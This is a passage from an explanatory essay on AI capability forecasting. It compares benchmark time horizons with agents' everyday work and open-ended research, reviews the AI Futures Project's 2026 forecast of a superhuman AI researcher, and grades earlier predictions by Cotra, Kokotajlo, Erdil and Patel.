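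If that is right, agents do better on checkable tasks mostly because they get feedback while they work, not because they practiced beforehand. This would weaken an important argument that practice is required, because we would expect fast progress on checkable tasks even if RL had contributed little. But the claim is one researcher's impression, and developers may have used RL to train the agents to use test results well.

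In Greenblatt's trials, agents did worse when they needed good ideas. On a difficult AI research task, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They mostly tried small adjustments and were poor at deciding which ideas were worth pursuing. Greenblatt thinks this kind of judgement comes from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and that it improves much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks.

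Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their project CRUX had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. METR's November update reports similar results. METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

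These results show a gap, but not that it is growing. Testing for growth would require repeated measurements of the same open-ended work, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Developers can't easily reward good judgement, but agents also get little feedback on it while they work, and models may not learn it well from ordinary text.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that everyday work is harder for agents than METR's tests. Greenblatt estimated that agents' time horizons are two or three times as long on the tests as on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October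 2026 than forecasts based on METR's series implied.

The two estimates use different reliability levels and come from different months, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if Naam's figures are right, most of agents' benchmark gains don't carry over to work at the companies that build the agents. This could be because agents need practice on each kind of work, or because of unclear instructions, missing context or a lack of good tests.

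### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

The size of this gap matters a great deal for forecasts of automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

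Their main evidence is METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the additional 0.9, AI adds 0.72 to the original rate of 1, for a total of about 1.7. The same calculation with METR's other assumptions about test difficulty gives figures from about 1.1 to 2.5.

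The forecasters combined several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, assuming a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

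Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret them well. A forecast that extends the trend in METR's index assumes that taste will keep up with recent progress, but the index mostly measures work that software can check. If models have to learn taste by practising research, and each attempt takes an expensive experiment to evaluate, taste could lag well behind. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought that AI was at least several years from matching top experts' research taste at the rate it was then improving. The forecast is more plausible if general training improves taste, or if fast engineering can make up for mediocre ideas.

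The group's earlier forecasts relied more on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knew what horizon would be long enough to replace human programmers, or how strongly to expect superexponential growth. METR notes in its list of limits that changing one assumption, about how much easier each doubling becomes, can move the group's date for an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. In August the group added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue. Both gave similar dates, so the forecast no longer depends on time horizons alone.

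### How earlier forecasts have fared

Measured progress has often been faster than careful forecasters expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she then wrote that her predictions for software already felt "much too conservative".

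Cotra had likewise found that progress on agent benchmarks was about twice as fast as she expected in 2023, while consumer agents lagged. This would fit with agents improving fastest on work that can be checked. But consumer products also have to be trustworthy with passwords and money, so they may lag even when a model has most of the skills it needs.

Kokotajlo made bolder predictions in the 2023 debate on AI timelines. He predicted that a model would be able to operate a computer in early 2024 and would be fine-tuned into a popular general-purpose agent later that year. He expected the agent to keep improving in late 2025 by practising on its customers' tasks, and superintelligence to follow in late 2026. Superintelligence has not arrived, but the early steps came in roughly the order he predicted, several months late. Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024, and OpenAI released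 deep research in early 2025.

His later scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted somewhat faster progress than first occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. By November, the group calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the scenario as a whole is ahead of schedule.

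Ege Erdil, another participant in the 2023 debate, expected full automation to take decades because he thought models would turn out to have weaknesses that benchmarks didn't reveal. It is too early to judge his timeline. Agents learned to sustain long software projects sooner than one might expect from his argument, but their poor judgement in open-ended research is the sort of weakness he had in mind.

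Patel's prediction about computer use isn't due yet either. In 2025, he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and invoices. METR found much shorter time horizons for visual computer use than for programming, which supports his view that computer use would lag behind. The gap is weaker evidence for his explanation, that each attempt takes hours to produce a reward, because METR attributes it partly to poor perception. An agent that misreads the screen may benefit much more from short exercises in reading screens than from practice on long tasks.
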